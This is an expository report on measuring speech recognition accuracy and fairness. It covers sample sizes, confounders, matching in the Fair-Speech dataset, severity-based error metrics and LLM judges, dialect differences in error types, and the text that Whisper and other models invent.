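Suppose that each group has n speakers, whose individual error rates spread around the group's true average with a standard deviation of s. The average of n speakers then has a variance of s²/n, and the difference between two such averages has a variance of 2s²/n. The square root of that is the standard error, the typical size of a difference due to chance:

standard error = s × √(2/n)

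Researchers call a difference significant when it is more than z_a standard errors from zero, where z_a depends on how often they will tolerate a false alarm. They also want a good chance, called the power of the test, of noticing a true gap of size d. For that, d must lie another z_b standard errors beyond the cutoff:

d = (z_a + z_b) × s × √(2/n)

Solving for n gives

n = 2(z_a + z_b)² s² / d²

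Herron and colleagues use a gap of 10 points (d = 0.10) and a spread of 15 points (s = 0.15), which they consider reasonable based on their own data. With 5% false alarms and 80% power, a two-sided test, which can detect a difference in either direction, has z_a = 1.96 and z_b = 0.84. The formula gives 2 × 7.84 × 0.0225 / 0.01, or about 35 speakers per group. A one-sided test, which checks only whether one particular group does worse, has z_a = 1.645 and needs about 28. Herron and colleagues call their test one-sided but report 35, the two-sided figure.

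Ten points is a very large gap. At the same spread, detecting a gap of 5 points requires about 141 speakers per group, and a gap of 2 points about 880. Error rates usually vary less between speakers when a system is accurate, so fewer speakers are needed. Recording each person for longer helps only a little, because it makes each individual's error rate more precise but doesn't reduce the differences between individuals. With four people per group, as in Scott and colleagues' 2022 test of four companies, a study with the same spread could reliably detect only gaps of about 30 points or more.

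Dividing speakers into many small groups also tends to exaggerate the differences between them. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, simulated 5,000 people divided into anything from 5 to 150 groups, and found that the usual summaries of differences between groups, including the gap between best and worst, overstated the true differences. If a model is right 80% of the time for everyone, chance will typically put the best and worst of five groups of 1,000 people roughly 3 percentage points apart. With 100 groups of 50, the gap will be roughly 28 points. An auditor who compares a system across 40 accents and two genders will therefore tend to find a bigger gap for accent, even if the system is equally accurate for everyone.

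Lum and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the variation that chance alone would produce:

true variance between groups ≈ observed variance − average squared standard error

Comparing groups in pairs creates a similar problem. Seven ethnic groups make 21 pairs, and at a 5% false-alarm rate, about one pair on average will show a significant difference even if all the groups are alike. Lin and colleagues point to standard procedures that adjust for the number of comparisons.

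### Confounders and overlapping traits

A group's error rate can be high because some other factor that raises errors, which statisticians call a confounder, is more common in that group. Herron and colleagues illustrate this with Parkinson's disease, which makes speech harder for software to recognize. Suppose that 1 man in 20 in a test set has the disease but only 1 woman in 100. If WER is 60% for speakers with Parkinson's and 10% for everyone else (invented rates), the men's average is 12.5% and the women's is 10.5%. The two-point gap comes entirely from the higher rate of Parkinson's among the men, not from a difference between men's and women's voices.

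Background noise and word difficulty can mislead in the same way, for instance if one group records in quiet offices or mentions more unusual names. In another simulation by Liu and colleagues, two groups had the same true error rate, but a confounder that raised errors by about 11% affected 90% of one group's clips and 10% of the other's. A plain comparison showed a significant difference 83.3% of the time. Including the confounder in the model cut this to 5.1%.

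Recording everyone in the same quiet conditions removes the noise problem but can hide a real gap between groups. Ginjala and colleagues showed this in tests with added noise. Wang and colleagues found the same with scripted conversations that they recorded on body cameras, indoors and in noisy places outdoors.

The accuracy gap between two groups can also depend on speakers' other traits. In the Dutch recordings that Feng and colleagues studied, the gap between male and female speakers was smallest among children, while the gap between speakers from Flanders and the Netherlands was largest among children and teenagers. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term intersectionality in 1989 for discrimination people can face because they belong to more than one disadvantaged group, as Black women do. An audit that reports results for Black speakers and for women separately can miss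 a problem that mainly affects Black women.

Dividing speakers more finely soon leaves too few in each group. Wang and colleagues recruited more than 2,300 people and balanced them by sex, age, race and accent. By their own standard, they had enough data for every pair of traits, but combining all four makes 120 groups. Putting 35 speakers in each would take 4,200 people, and the largest of their four test sets has 911.

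Researchers can merge groups that have no known reason to differ, such as people in their thirties and forties, whose voices change little. They can also combine rare first languages as "other", but that group's average doesn't show how well the software works for, say, Tagalog speakers. *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings of self-supervised speech recognition* (2026) instead keeps only speakers with the most common combinations of traits. This prevents some confounding, but the researchers acknowledge that it ignores people with uncommon combinations.

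### What matching changed in Fair-Speech

Meta's Fair-Speech dataset contains 26,471 recordings from 593 paid speakers in the United States, who reported their own age, gender, ethnicity, income and first language. The speakers made up their own voice commands in response to broad prompts, such as how they would search for a song, instead of all reading the same sentences. The gaps that Ginjala and colleagues found on this dataset can therefore reflect word choice as well as pronunciation.

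Some groups have few speakers, even when they have many recordings. The 749 recordings by Middle Eastern or North African speakers come from only 17 people. There are 22 Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander speakers, compared with 124 white speakers and 180 Black speakers. Men made far more of the Black speakers' recordings than women did.

Herron and colleagues ran Whisper-medium and two versions of wav2vec 2.0 on these recordings. Their first results resembled Meta's, and several looked suspicious. People aged 31 to 45 had higher error rates than every other age group, though nothing about their voices plausibly explained it. Men had about twice the error rate of women, a much larger difference than other research has found. Native English speakers did slightly worse than average, while several groups of non-native speakers did better.

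To separate the effects of each trait, they compared only groups that differed in one, such as men and women of the same age, ethnicity, income and first language. They calculated the relative error for each group, then tested whether the average across all these comparisons differed from zero. The table shows the error rates Meta reported for Whisper-large-v2, and its last column gives Herron and colleagues' findings on their three models.

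| Trait | Higher WER | Lower WER | After matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Men, 7.91% | Women, 3.86% | No significant overall gap |
| Age | 31–45, 7.48% | 46–65, 3.65% | No significant overall gap |
| Ethnicity | Black speakers, 9.52% | White speakers, 3.96% | Black speakers worse than average, white speakers better |
| First language | English, 6.11% | Other, 3.78% | No consistent gap once ethnicity is taken into account |

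Matching native and non-native English speakers on every trait left too few speakers to compare, so Herron and colleagues divided only the native speakers by ethnicity. All three models had higher error rates for Black native speakers than for any other group. Non-native speakers had seemed to do better than native speakers because the native average included these Black speakers. Men were overrepresented among the Black speakers, which probably explains part of the gender gap too.

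The finding about Black speakers is strong because it held across different models and combinations of traits. The findings of no gap are weaker. Herron and colleagues think they can reasonably rule out broad effects of gender, age and income, but the five traits in Meta's categories make 336 possible combinations for 593 people. Women had much higher error rates than men in some matched groups and much lower rates in others. A test on so few speakers per group can easily miss a moderate gap.

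They also removed speakers whose error rates were more than three standard deviations from the average, including some with rates above 100%. That makes sense for estimating how a trait usually affects accuracy, because one strange recording can distort a small group's results. It would be a mistake for a hospital, because such speakers would be the patients whose notes are most likely to be wrong. An audit for a buyer should include them and report how many there are.

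Among the most narrowly defined groups, Whisper's error rate was highest for a group of Native Hawaiian speakers, although its error rate for Native Hawaiians overall was much lower than for Black speakers. The sample-size formula accepts a group with fewer people if its gap is large, so it favors groups that look extreme by chance, as Herron and colleagues warn. The sensible response is to record more Native Hawaiian speakers before concluding anything.

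### When controls hide a real gap

Matching can also hide the gap between Black and white speakers. If researchers control for background noise, vocabulary and enough features of the dialect, the gap may disappear from their results, but a Black witness's transcript will be no more accurate. In the 2020 audit, Black speakers in Rochester, who used few AAE features, had error rates close to those of white Californians. Controlling for dialect would therefore shrink the racial gap, even though dialect is largely how the gap arises.

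Economists and lawyers call this problem included-variable bias. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) explains it with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 US Supreme Court case. The company required a high school diploma for promotion, which kept out many Black employees and had little to do with the work. An analysis that compared only people with the same education could have found little or no racial gap, because it would have controlled for the unfair rule itself. Jung and colleagues also found the effect in data on 2.2 million police stops in New York. Racial disparities in searches were substantially larger when they controlled only for the estimated risk that a person carried a weapon than when they controlled for everything on record.

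Some controls are still necessary, and which ones depends on what the audit is meant to measure. Men are overrepresented among Fair-Speech's Black speakers by an accident of recruitment. A court's witnesses won't have the same mix of men and women, so leaving the imbalance uncorrected would misstate the gap in accuracy they will face. Differences in dialect will be present in actual use, and so will differences in street noise if a police force's cameras record one neighborhood in heavier traffic than another. An audit of the accuracy people actually get should not control for either.

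The Institute of Medicine defines a disparity as a difference in the quality of care that health status and clinical need do not explain, according to *Propensity score analysis for health care disparities*. This definition is a useful model for speech recognition, which has no obvious equivalent of clinical need, since nothing about a person's dialect makes a less accurate record appropriate.

Health researchers also add controls in steps and report the gap at each one. *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Health Care Experiences for Veterans* presents the unadjusted ratings, then adjusts for age, sex, health and type of care, then for location and the supply of doctors, and finally for education, income and insurance. In research on emergency surgery, adjusting for which hospital treated each patient substantially reduced the gap in outcomes between Black and white patients. The original gap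 was still real, but the result suggested that the hospitals were the place to intervene. Similarly, if a gap in speech recognition errors shrinks once researchers account for noise, a police force would have reason to get better microphones.

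## How much an error changes the meaning

The comparisons between speaker groups so far mostly count wrong words. A court or a clinic also needs to know how those errors affect the meaning. The severity of an error is how far it could mislead someone who relies on the transcript for a particular purpose. A critical error is one severe enough to affect a decision about someone.

Two easier measurements are often used in place of severity. Textual difference is the number of words changed, which WER counts. Similarity of meaning is how close two sentences are in what they express, which a program can estimate. Neither accounts for the reader's purpose. In Harrington and colleagues' recordings of young British men, the software turned "I didn't know that" into "I don't know that", a one-word difference that changes the meaning from past to present ignorance. This hardly matters in a chat between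 friends, but in a fraud interview the main question may be when the suspect learned something. The two sentences are the same in both settings, so comparing them can't show how severe the error is, and a severity scale has to specify who is reading and why.

### How two clinicians rated errors

Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) built such a scale for medicine in *WER is Unaware*. They used 21 mock consultations with general practitioners, transcribed by Deepgram's software, and 21 real follow-up calls after cataract surgery, transcribed by Google's. An automated agent sold by the company Ufonia made the real calls. The researchers discarded every patient utterance that the software got entirely right and kept 298 with some difference, which were eleven words long on average.

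Two eye doctors compared what the patient said with what the software wrote, with the preceding turns for context. They had to decide whether reading only the transcript would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. The instructions included these examples:

| Score | Effect on the clinician | Patient's words | Transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change in understanding | it's not painful, just a bit gritty | not painful, just bit gritty that's all |
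| 1 | A change with minimal clinical impact | the odd cigarette. But i don't vape | social cigarettes and vape anything |
| 2 | A change with significant clinical impact | it's not painful, just a bit gritty | it's painful |

Under the instructions, mistakes in addresses and other administrative details score 0 because they don't concern the patient's condition, but a receptionist posting an appointment letter would score a wrong address differently.

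The two doctors gave the same score 79% of the time. Since most of the errors were harmless, two raters would often agree by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The doctors' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.54, a level researchers usually call moderate. Most of the disagreements were about whether an error had no impact or a minimal one. The doctors then met and settled on one score for each utterance.

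Ellis and colleagues tested 28 automatic metrics against these scores, using the 278 utterances that still contained errors after they removed fillers such as "um". They used Kendall's tau to measure how well the rankings matched. It is 0 for unrelated rankings and 1 for identical ones, though it can't reach 1 here because many utterances share a score.

| Metric | What it compares | Kendall's tau (size) |
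|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | Shared strings of up to four words | 0.13 |
| WER | Words changed, dropped or added | 0.21 |
| BERTScore | Similarity of meaning, word by word | 0.23 |
| SBERT similarity | Similarity of meaning, whole sentence | 0.32 |
| Small inference model | Whether each sentence follows from the other | 0.42 |

The last row had the strongest link of the 28, but it is still weak. WER averaged only 15 points higher for errors with significant impact than for harmless ones, in a sample with an average WER of about 50%.

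For one pair of utterances, all 28 metrics rated the transcript with the more serious error as the better one. A patient with shallow breath was asked about swollen lips and a closing throat, which are signs of a severe allergic reaction. The patient answered "Not throat" and described a feeling in the lips. The software wrote "not so" and added a stray "I", for a WER of 12%. The doctors scored this as significant because the transcript no longer rules out a closing throat. Another patient, asked about nausea, had "been feeling fine actually", which the software transcribed as "it's sitting fine actually". The doctors scored this as harmless, though the WER was 33%.

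The researchers picked that pair to make their point, and they also chose the sample for its errors. They added mock-consultation utterances with a WER between 40% and 100% and left out perfect transcripts. In ordinary use most utterances may be transcribed correctly, and for those a WER of zero correctly predicts no harm, so including them would have strengthened the correlation. The study therefore shows only that, once an utterance contains an error, WER is a poor guide to how much the error matters. Someone deciding which passages to check against the audio needs to know how much the errors matter.

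The result is also limited because both raters were eye doctors, though more than half the utterances came from general practice. Ufonia employs several of the researchers and would benefit if hospitals accepted a cheap automatic test of transcription safety. The company can't share its own calls, but the team published the scores for the mock consultations, so outsiders can check that part.

### Errors that look right

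Harrington and colleagues were not assessing transcripts for a particular reader, such as a doctor or detective, so they used more general criteria. They recorded whether each substitution in their thirteen transcripts kept the original meaning, whether it made sense in context and how much it sounded like the speaker's words. Roughly 790 of the software's 1,341 errors were substitutions.

Of these substitutions, 88.5% lost the original meaning. About half made sense in context, and more than two-thirds sounded at least partly like the speaker's words. The most worrying are the 26.5% that did all three. They amount to about 210 errors in 65 minutes of speech, or roughly three a minute.

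These are some of the substitutions that lost the meaning:

| Speaker | Software | Makes sense? |
|---|---|---|
| I did look at that | I didn't look at that | Yes |
| When's he coming? | When did you come in? | Yes |
| It's just where you live | It's just the way you live | Yes |
| You support Leicester | You sport less time | No |
| British Gas, NPower | British cars and power | No |

A reader who sees "You sport less time" knows that something went wrong and can check the recording, if there is one. But nothing would make the reader suspect an error in "I didn't look at that," which reverses what the speaker said.

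The transcripts often had names wrong. "Bradford" came out as "Baffin", "Brazil" and "profile". "Eccleshill", a district of the city, became "a cool little". Among the Sikh terms, "Khalsa Panth", the community of initiated Sikhs, became "Khartoum", and "Siri Hazur Sahib", a holy site, became "silly has also". "Akalis" became "colleagues", an error that would be easy to miss in a sentence about a group of people. Even the transcript with the fewest errors had two wrong place names.

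Newer systems also get names wrong more often than other words, to different degrees. In *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a November test of live dictation, Deepgram's system got 81% of names and 91% of other words right. One version of Google's Gemini got 95% and 97% right, a gap small enough to be chance. Names identify people, places and drugs, so a police force or hospital should ask for a separate error rate on names.

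Harrington and colleagues point out that losing the meaning doesn't always make a significant difference, so the 88.5% doesn't measure how serious the errors are. Transcribing "didn't know" as "don't know" counts as lost meaning whatever the setting. Harrington's 2024 thesis had used a scale with a category for consequences, which divided substitutions into "minor" and "potentially major". Most were "potentially major", which gives a reviewer little help in deciding what to check first.

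The percentages also leave out deletions and insertions, which the team counted but did not score for meaning. Many were harmless, but one deletion removed eleven seconds of speech, about fifty words.

The figure for errors that look and sound right is probably too low. The researchers made the reference transcripts by correcting the software's output, one after another. Despite their phonetic training, they missed several errors in the early rounds and needed several drafts of each transcript. Any error they missed in every round would count as correct, and they were most likely to miss errors that make sense and sound right.

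### Metrics that score meaning

Several metrics try to capture meaning without a human rater. They use a neural network that turns text into long lists of numbers, called embeddings, and gives similar lists to words that appear in similar contexts. Cosine similarity compares two lists, and a value near 1 means that they are almost alike. Semantic distance makes one list for each whole sentence and compares the two. BERTScore makes a list for each word. It pairs every reference word with the most similar word in the transcript and averages the similarities, which gives the recall, R. Then it does the same from the transcript to the reference, which gives the precision, P. The final score combines them:

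BERTScore = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

Ellis and colleagues use "some mild pain" and "no mild pain" to illustrate what similarity can miss. Suppose a system transcribes the first phrase as the second, which removes the symptom. If, with invented numbers, "some" and "no" have a similarity of 0.70 and the two matching words score 0.95 each, the average is 0.87, and so is the BERTScore. (Identical words can score below 1 because the network also takes their neighbors into account.) The transcript "some slight pain" only rewords the symptom, but it would also score 0.87 if "slight" and "mild" had a similarity of 0.70.

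These metrics are better at discounting harmless changes than at detecting small, dangerous ones. Tobin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing ASR Model Quality on Disordered Speech using BERTScore*, compared BERTScore and WER with speech-language pathologists' ratings of transcripts of people with speech impairments. BERTScore matched the ratings better, particularly where the software had changed only a contraction or the formatting. This makes it a better measure than WER for people who need usable captions or working voice commands.

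Shor, Bi and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical BERTScore*, gave medical words extra weight. They compute BERTScore twice, once on all the words and once on about 20,000 medical terms plus numbers, and combine the two:

Clinical BERTScore = k × BERTScore(medical words) + (1 − k) × BERTScore(all words)

To set k and test the result, they showed 18 clinicians 149 sentences from colonoscopy videos, each with two faulty transcripts, and asked which transcript was less useful. In one sentence, a patient "elects to go under Propofol sedation". One transcript replaced Propofol, an anesthetic, with Prilosec, a heartburn drug, and the other changed "elects" to "selects". With k at 0.4, the best value, Clinical BERTScore matched the clinicians' majority choice 75.9% of the time, compared with 67.2% for plain BERTScore.

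The improvement comes from a small number of sentences. The researchers tuned the metric on half the sentences and tested it on the other half, leaving out those on which the clinicians had no majority view. The reported percentages are consistent with a test set of 58 sentences, so the medical weighting corrected about five. Where more than four-fifths of the clinicians agreed, it raised the score from 84.4% to 87.5%, probably a difference of one sentence.

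The word list also has gaps. When "feeding vessels" (blood vessels that supply a polyp) became "seeding vessels", the metric underrated the error because "vessel" was on the list and "feeding" was not. The metric would probably also underrate the change from "some pain" to "no pain", because neither "some" nor "no" is a disease, drug, treatment or finding. The extra weight would go to "pain", which the transcript got right.

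Behling (2026), in *MedWER*, takes the list idea further, scoring errors only on 19,373 fixed terms for drugs, diagnoses, symptoms and causes of injury. Because the list is fixed, scores don't change when a company updates the model that picks out medical words. The list also catches errors that an overall WER can hide, such as a wrong drug name in a transcript that is 95% correct. But *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* (2026), a review of speech recognition in clinical documentation, found that significant errors persist in negation, left versus right, drug names and measurements. A list of medical terms would miss some of these, such as a dropped "not" before a correctly transcribed symptom.

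A hospital can't correct for this by multiplying WER by an average harm per error, because that average changes with the recording. *Beyond WER* (2026) ran clean and noisy audio of 272 simulated consultations through the same note-writing software. Some of the output was unsafe even with clean audio. Each additional recognition error did unusually high damage in mild background noise, but less in heavier noise because many of the extra errors hit less important words. Safety violations rose markedly with noise while the software's advice on urgency stayed fairly stable, so a clinician who checked only that final advice would have missed the problem.

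### Language models as judges

Unlike similarity scores, large language models can take the whole exchange into account when comparing two versions of a sentence. Ellis and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to apply their three-point scale. It rated examples that the doctors had already scored, and the researchers pointed out its mistakes and had it rewrite its own instructions. The scoring penalized it most for calling a significant error harmless. They used 218 utterances to revise the instructions, 30 to choose among the versions and 50 for the final test.

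The judge matched the doctors' agreed scores on 45 of the 50, or 90%, with a margin of error from 82% to 96%. The doctors' own initial scores matched the agreed ones 94% and 80% of the time. This doesn't show that the judge is as good as any clinician, because the agreed scores came from the same two doctors, and a third doctor might have scored differently. The judge and both doctors did worst on errors of minimal impact.

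The result also applies to only one model. With the same instructions, GPT-5 reached a kappa of 0.46, compared with 0.79 for Gemini over repeated runs. Gemini had an advantage because the researchers had tuned the instructions on it. A hospital that replaces the model in such a judge would have to validate the judge again.

The judge's instructions need as much scrutiny as the accuracy figure. The final version treats "two days" becoming "two weeks", and "once a day" becoming "twice a day", as minor errors unlikely to cause immediate harm. That may be reasonable when a patient is describing how often an eye itches, but if they are reporting how often they take a blood thinner, the error could hide a double dose. The judge would apply the same lenient rules to thousands of consultations, so a clinician who knows the intended use should approve them first.

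Other studies report high agreement between language models and people, but mostly on easier questions. *Evaluation of Automatic Speech Recognition Using Generative Large Language Models* (2026) found that the models agreed with human annotators 92% to 94% of the time on which of two transcripts was better, ahead of WER and the meaning-based metrics. Choosing the better transcript can help a buyer compare two products, but it can't show whether either is safe. In *Interactive ASR* (2026), a model judged whether 120 pairs of sentences meant the same thing. Its answers correlated with the average human judgment at 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match, and individual experts averaged 0.81. *Generative vs. Encoder Large Language Models for ASR Evaluation* (2026) examined severity grading itself and found that the models ordered errors consistently, but their categories correlated only moderately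 with numerical scores of meaning.

Models can also weigh errors differently than people do. *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025) tested this on descriptions of pictures. People rated color errors and age errors very differently, but GPT-4o's ratings of the two did not differ significantly when it could see the picture. A model's judgments can also depend on the order in which it sees the material, so *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026) swaps the order and combines several rounds of judgments. This makes the results more consistent, but it can't correct a model that misjudges which errors matter.

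Dialect makes errors harder to judge, because a difference in spelling or grammar may be harmless or may change the meaning. *WAXAL* (2026), a collection of speech in African languages, used Gemini 3.1 Pro to score transcripts in 19 languages as 1 for meaning preserved, 0.5 for partly preserved and 0 for lost. The model was instructed to distinguish harmless variation in dialect or spelling from critical errors. Its scores correlated with native speakers' scores at 0.74 in Akan and 0.68 in Amharic, based on about fifty examples each. The scores are useful for comparing languages, but a single score could easily be wrong. The results also don't show how the model would handle the habitual "be" of AAE.

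### Severity by dialect

If the errors in one group's transcripts tend to be more severe, two groups can have the same WER and suffer different harm. The relation is simple:

critical errors per 1,000 words = 1,000 × WER × (critical errors / all errors)

As an invented example, suppose two groups both have a WER of 10%, but 5% of errors are critical in the first group and 15% in the second. The first group gets 5 critical errors per 1,000 words and the second gets 15. Any comparison based on WER alone would show no difference between them.

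Harrington (2023), in *Incorporating automatic speech recognition methods into the transcription of police-suspect interviews*, found signs of such a difference in Britain. The recordings came from mock police interviews in which young men, two with Standard Southern British English accents and two with West Yorkshire accents, played suspected drug traffickers. Harrington ran eight short utterances from each speaker through Amazon's, Google's and Rev's services, once in studio quality and once with added noise.

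Word error rate was higher for the Yorkshire speakers in nearly every condition, but the difference was not statistically significant. The kinds of error differed more clearly. In studio quality, 55.6% of the errors for southern speakers were deletions, mostly of short grammatical words and fillers. For Yorkshire speakers, 62.5% were substitutions, and most of those involved content words, such as nouns and verbs. Amazon's service was the most accurate of the three, and its errors show the pattern:

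| Amazon's errors | Southern, studio | Yorkshire, studio | Southern, noise | Yorkshire, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WER | 13.9% | 19.2% | 15.4% | 26.4% |
| All errors | 36 | 47 | 40 | 65 |
| Deletions | 20 | 13 | 26 | 16 |
| Substitutions | 16 | 33 | 14 | 46 |
| Substituted content words | 6 | 16 | 5 | 29 |

In studio-quality audio, the Yorkshire speakers' WER was 1.4 times the southern speakers', but they had 2.7 times as many substituted content words. With noise, the ratios were 1.7 and 5.8. A police force that looked only at WER would have seriously underestimated the difference in substituted content words.

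Harrington argues that false information usually does more harm than missing information in a criminal case. Dropping three words from "packet of gum in the car" leaves "gum in car", which is clumsy but still innocent. Changing one word, "gum" to "gun", could incriminate the speaker.

The substitution count is an unreliable measure of harm. A deletion can be critical, as when a transcript loses the "not" in "not painful". Many of the Yorkshire substitutions were also easy to spot. "Giving him an haircut" became "giving him an airport", and a remark about staff turnover became "it's bitter cutting chocolate stuff". Several of the southern speakers' errors were subtler, such as "finish" becoming "finished". Harrington judged that a person could probably correct Amazon's transcripts faster than they could type new ones. The harm to readers depends on whether someone notices and corrects the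 errors.

The sample is also tiny, with two speakers per accent and 32 utterances in all. One southern speaker had much higher error rates than the other. Harrington excluded nearly all names, so the study can't show the errors in names that did the most obvious damage in the later recordings from Bradford and Leicester. The study shows that WER can hide a difference in the type of error, but the size of that difference among Yorkshire speakers generally remains unknown.

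Other work also finds that errors concentrate on the words that carry the content. In *PAREDA* (2026), a set of research discussions among people with different accents, the average error rate was 45.8% for technical terms and 7.6% for grammatical words. The 45.8% average gives rare and common terms equal weight. Across all occurrences of technical terms, the software got 35 of 117 wrong (30%), still several times the rate for grammatical words. *A Multi-Dialectal Dataset for German Dialect ASR and Dialect-to-Standard Speech Translation* found that Whisper correctly transcribed 86% of the words that the dialect and the standard language shared, but got 63% of dialect-specific words wrong. If these words carry the speaker's meaning, the overall error rate understates how much meaning is lost.

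No known study rates the severity of speech recognition errors on one scale and compares the results across dialects. The closest on accents is *The Multicultural Medical Assistant* (2025), which found substantially higher error rates on medical terms in Nigerian-accented speech. However, it counts "hypertension" becoming "high tension" as one error, and the researchers acknowledge that such counts may not reflect clinical impact. Walker compared the same content in two dialects and found more mistakes in AAE, many of them legally important. The Philadelphia study of court reporters classified errors by whether they changed the substance, but it had no standard English recordings for comparison.

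The division of labor among researchers probably explains much of this gap. Cunningham and colleagues found that technical researchers mostly measure differences in error rates, while those who study how people use the technology look at experience and harm. In their survey of speech fairness, Lin and colleagues note that groups can be compared on any property of the output, such as toxicity. Groups could also be compared on the severity of errors. Teleki, Wenzel and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI*, call for measuring the consequences of errors directly, in the settings where they occur.

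Such a comparison would need more speech than a WER audit because critical errors are less common. If they occurred independently, a count of 100 would be accurate to within about 20%. At 5 critical errors per 1,000 words, reaching that count would take 20,000 words per group, or about two hours of speech. In practice, errors cluster by speaker, so the recordings would have to be longer and come from many people.

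The raters would also have to know the dialect. A severity rating compares what a rater understands from the transcript with what they understand from the reference. The Philadelphia court reporters paraphrased only a third of the AAE sentences correctly. A rater with the same difficulty could misread "He don't be in that neighborhood" in a correct reference, see a transcript that matches the misreading, and score a critical error as harmless.

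## Invented text, and whether human checking catches errors

When software writes "He won't be" for "He don't be", it gets a word wrong, but the speaker did say something similar, and anyone who plays the recording can hear where the mistake came from. Speech recognizers also write words, and sometimes whole sentences, that have no source in the audio. *Out of the Box, into the Clinic* (2025), a study of speech recognition for older Dutch adults, distinguishes three kinds of error:

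- A mishearing confuses similar sounds, as when "this guy" becomes "the sky".
- A hallucination, or invented text, has no link in sound or meaning with what the speaker said.
- Looping repeats words that the speaker did say, as in "Welcome to Amsterdam to Amsterdam to Amsterdam".

Listeners can tell invented text from a mishearing fairly reliably. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to play each clip and mark any part of the transcript with "no phonetic correspondence" to the audio. By that test, "Brazil" for "Bradford" is a mishearing, since the two words share sounds. Pairs of annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.87, compared with 0.54 for the two eye doctors who rated the severity of errors.

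### Why software fills silence

*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) attributes invented text to how Whisper generates words. Clear speech leaves its decoder few plausible choices. If the audio contains only a hum, the decoder relies mostly on which words usually follow which, so it writes a likely sentence. The formula used in older recognizers, P(audio | words) × P(words), gives the same intuition. When the sound fits every sentence equally badly, P(audio | words) is the same for all of them, so the recognizer picks the most common sentence.

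To leave a silent clip blank, the decoder has to stop before it outputs a word, and Zolkepli argues that it is worst at stopping. It often outputs stock phrases such as "Thank you for watching" instead, probably because it was trained on video subtitles.

Newer models, which developers often train on Whisper's transcripts, can also invent text. Developers filter out Whisper's invented transcripts first, but Zolkepli points out that this also removes examples that could teach a new model to write nothing when there is no speech. Developers also cut training recordings to the parts with speech, so the new model rarely gets a clip whose correct transcript is blank.

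### The 2023 recordings

The best-known measurement of invented text, *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), is now mainly of historical interest because it tested 2023 versions of Whisper. It used interviews with 437 Americans, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The participants talked about their lives, retold fairy tales or described pictures. The researchers cut nearly 40 hours of audio into 13,140 clips of about a sentence each.

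The researchers ran every clip through Whisper twice, in April and May 2023, because invented text tended to change between runs while correct text stayed the same. One speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter". The April transcript added "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter", and the May one added an instruction to dip something in egg wash. A program picked out clips whose two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than the human transcript. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed invented text in 187 clips, or 1.4%. The true figure was probably higher, since the method missed any invention that came out the same both times.

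The 187 clips produced 312 transcripts with invented text, and 38% of those contained something harmful. Violence, sexual content or stereotypes appeared in 19% of the 312, made-up names, relationships or illnesses in 13%, and the language of video presenters or links to websites in 8%. After one speaker described a call to the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, Whisper added a "blood-soaked stroller". After another mentioned three men who took care of them, Whisper named two of the men and had the speaker "command the inmates".

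Whisper invented text in 1.7% of the clips from people with aphasia and 1.2% of the clips from people without it. The gap remained, at 1.8% and 1.1%, when the researchers compared people of similar age, education and other traits. They suspected that pauses contributed to the gap. On average, 41% of a clip from a speaker with aphasia contained no voice, compared with 15% for the others.

Pauses probably explain only part of the gap. Within each group, clips with invented text had only slightly more silence than the rest (42.4% against 40.6% for speakers with aphasia). In the researchers' statistical model, the difference in pauses between the groups would raise the odds of invented text by about 28%, and having aphasia raised them by a further 44%, though the second estimate is uncertain. Only 27 Black speakers took part, too few to show whether they fare worse. Koenecke and colleagues suggest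 that other speakers who pause a lot, such as very old people and people using a second language, may face the same risk.

"Careless Whisper" reports no comparable invented text when the same 187 clips were run through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev, and concludes that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But the clips were chosen because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison couldn't reveal clips on which only a competitor failed.

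### Whether the rate has fallen

Whisper has probably improved on ordinary speech. When the researchers reran the 187 clips in December 2023, only 12 still produced invented text. Nine of the 12 came from speakers with aphasia, so the improvement helped them less. In 2026, Harrington and colleagues transcribed sixty-five minutes of British speech with CrisperWhisper, a variant designed to reduce invented text, and found one such error, a fifteen-word utterance that the software wrote twice.

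Barański and colleagues tested seven leading open models from the 2025 leaderboard on recordings of company earnings calls. All seven invented text, including three from NVIDIA, so the problem is not specific to OpenAI. The rates ranged from 21.4% of clips for CrisperWhisper to 43.8% for Whisper large-v2, with the newer large-v3 at 23.8%. The researchers picked the clips on which the models disagreed most, so these rates don't represent everyday use.

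Newer models that pass audio to a large language model also invent text. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) reports low hallucination rates for Qwen-2-Audio and Voxtral-3B on parliamentary speeches, but rates of up to 20% on noisier phone calls. An automatic rule labelled the transcripts, so some of those counted as hallucinations may be severe mishearings.

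Rates of invented text are much higher for audio without speech, though results for the same model, Whisper large-v3, vary widely between tests. An earlier study by Barański's group found text in 40.3% of non-speech clips, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). Aparin, Popov and colleagues measured 86.9% on another set in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026).

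| Recordings | System | Clips with invented text |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews (Koenecke and colleagues) | Whisper, spring 2023 | 1.4% |
| Difficult earnings-call clips (Barański and colleagues) | Whisper large-v3 | 23.8% |
| Non-speech sounds, 2025 test | Whisper large-v3 | 40.3% |
| Quiet room noise (Zolkepli) | Whisper large-v3 | 61.9% |
| Non-speech sounds (Aparin and colleagues) | Whisper large-v3 | 86.9% |

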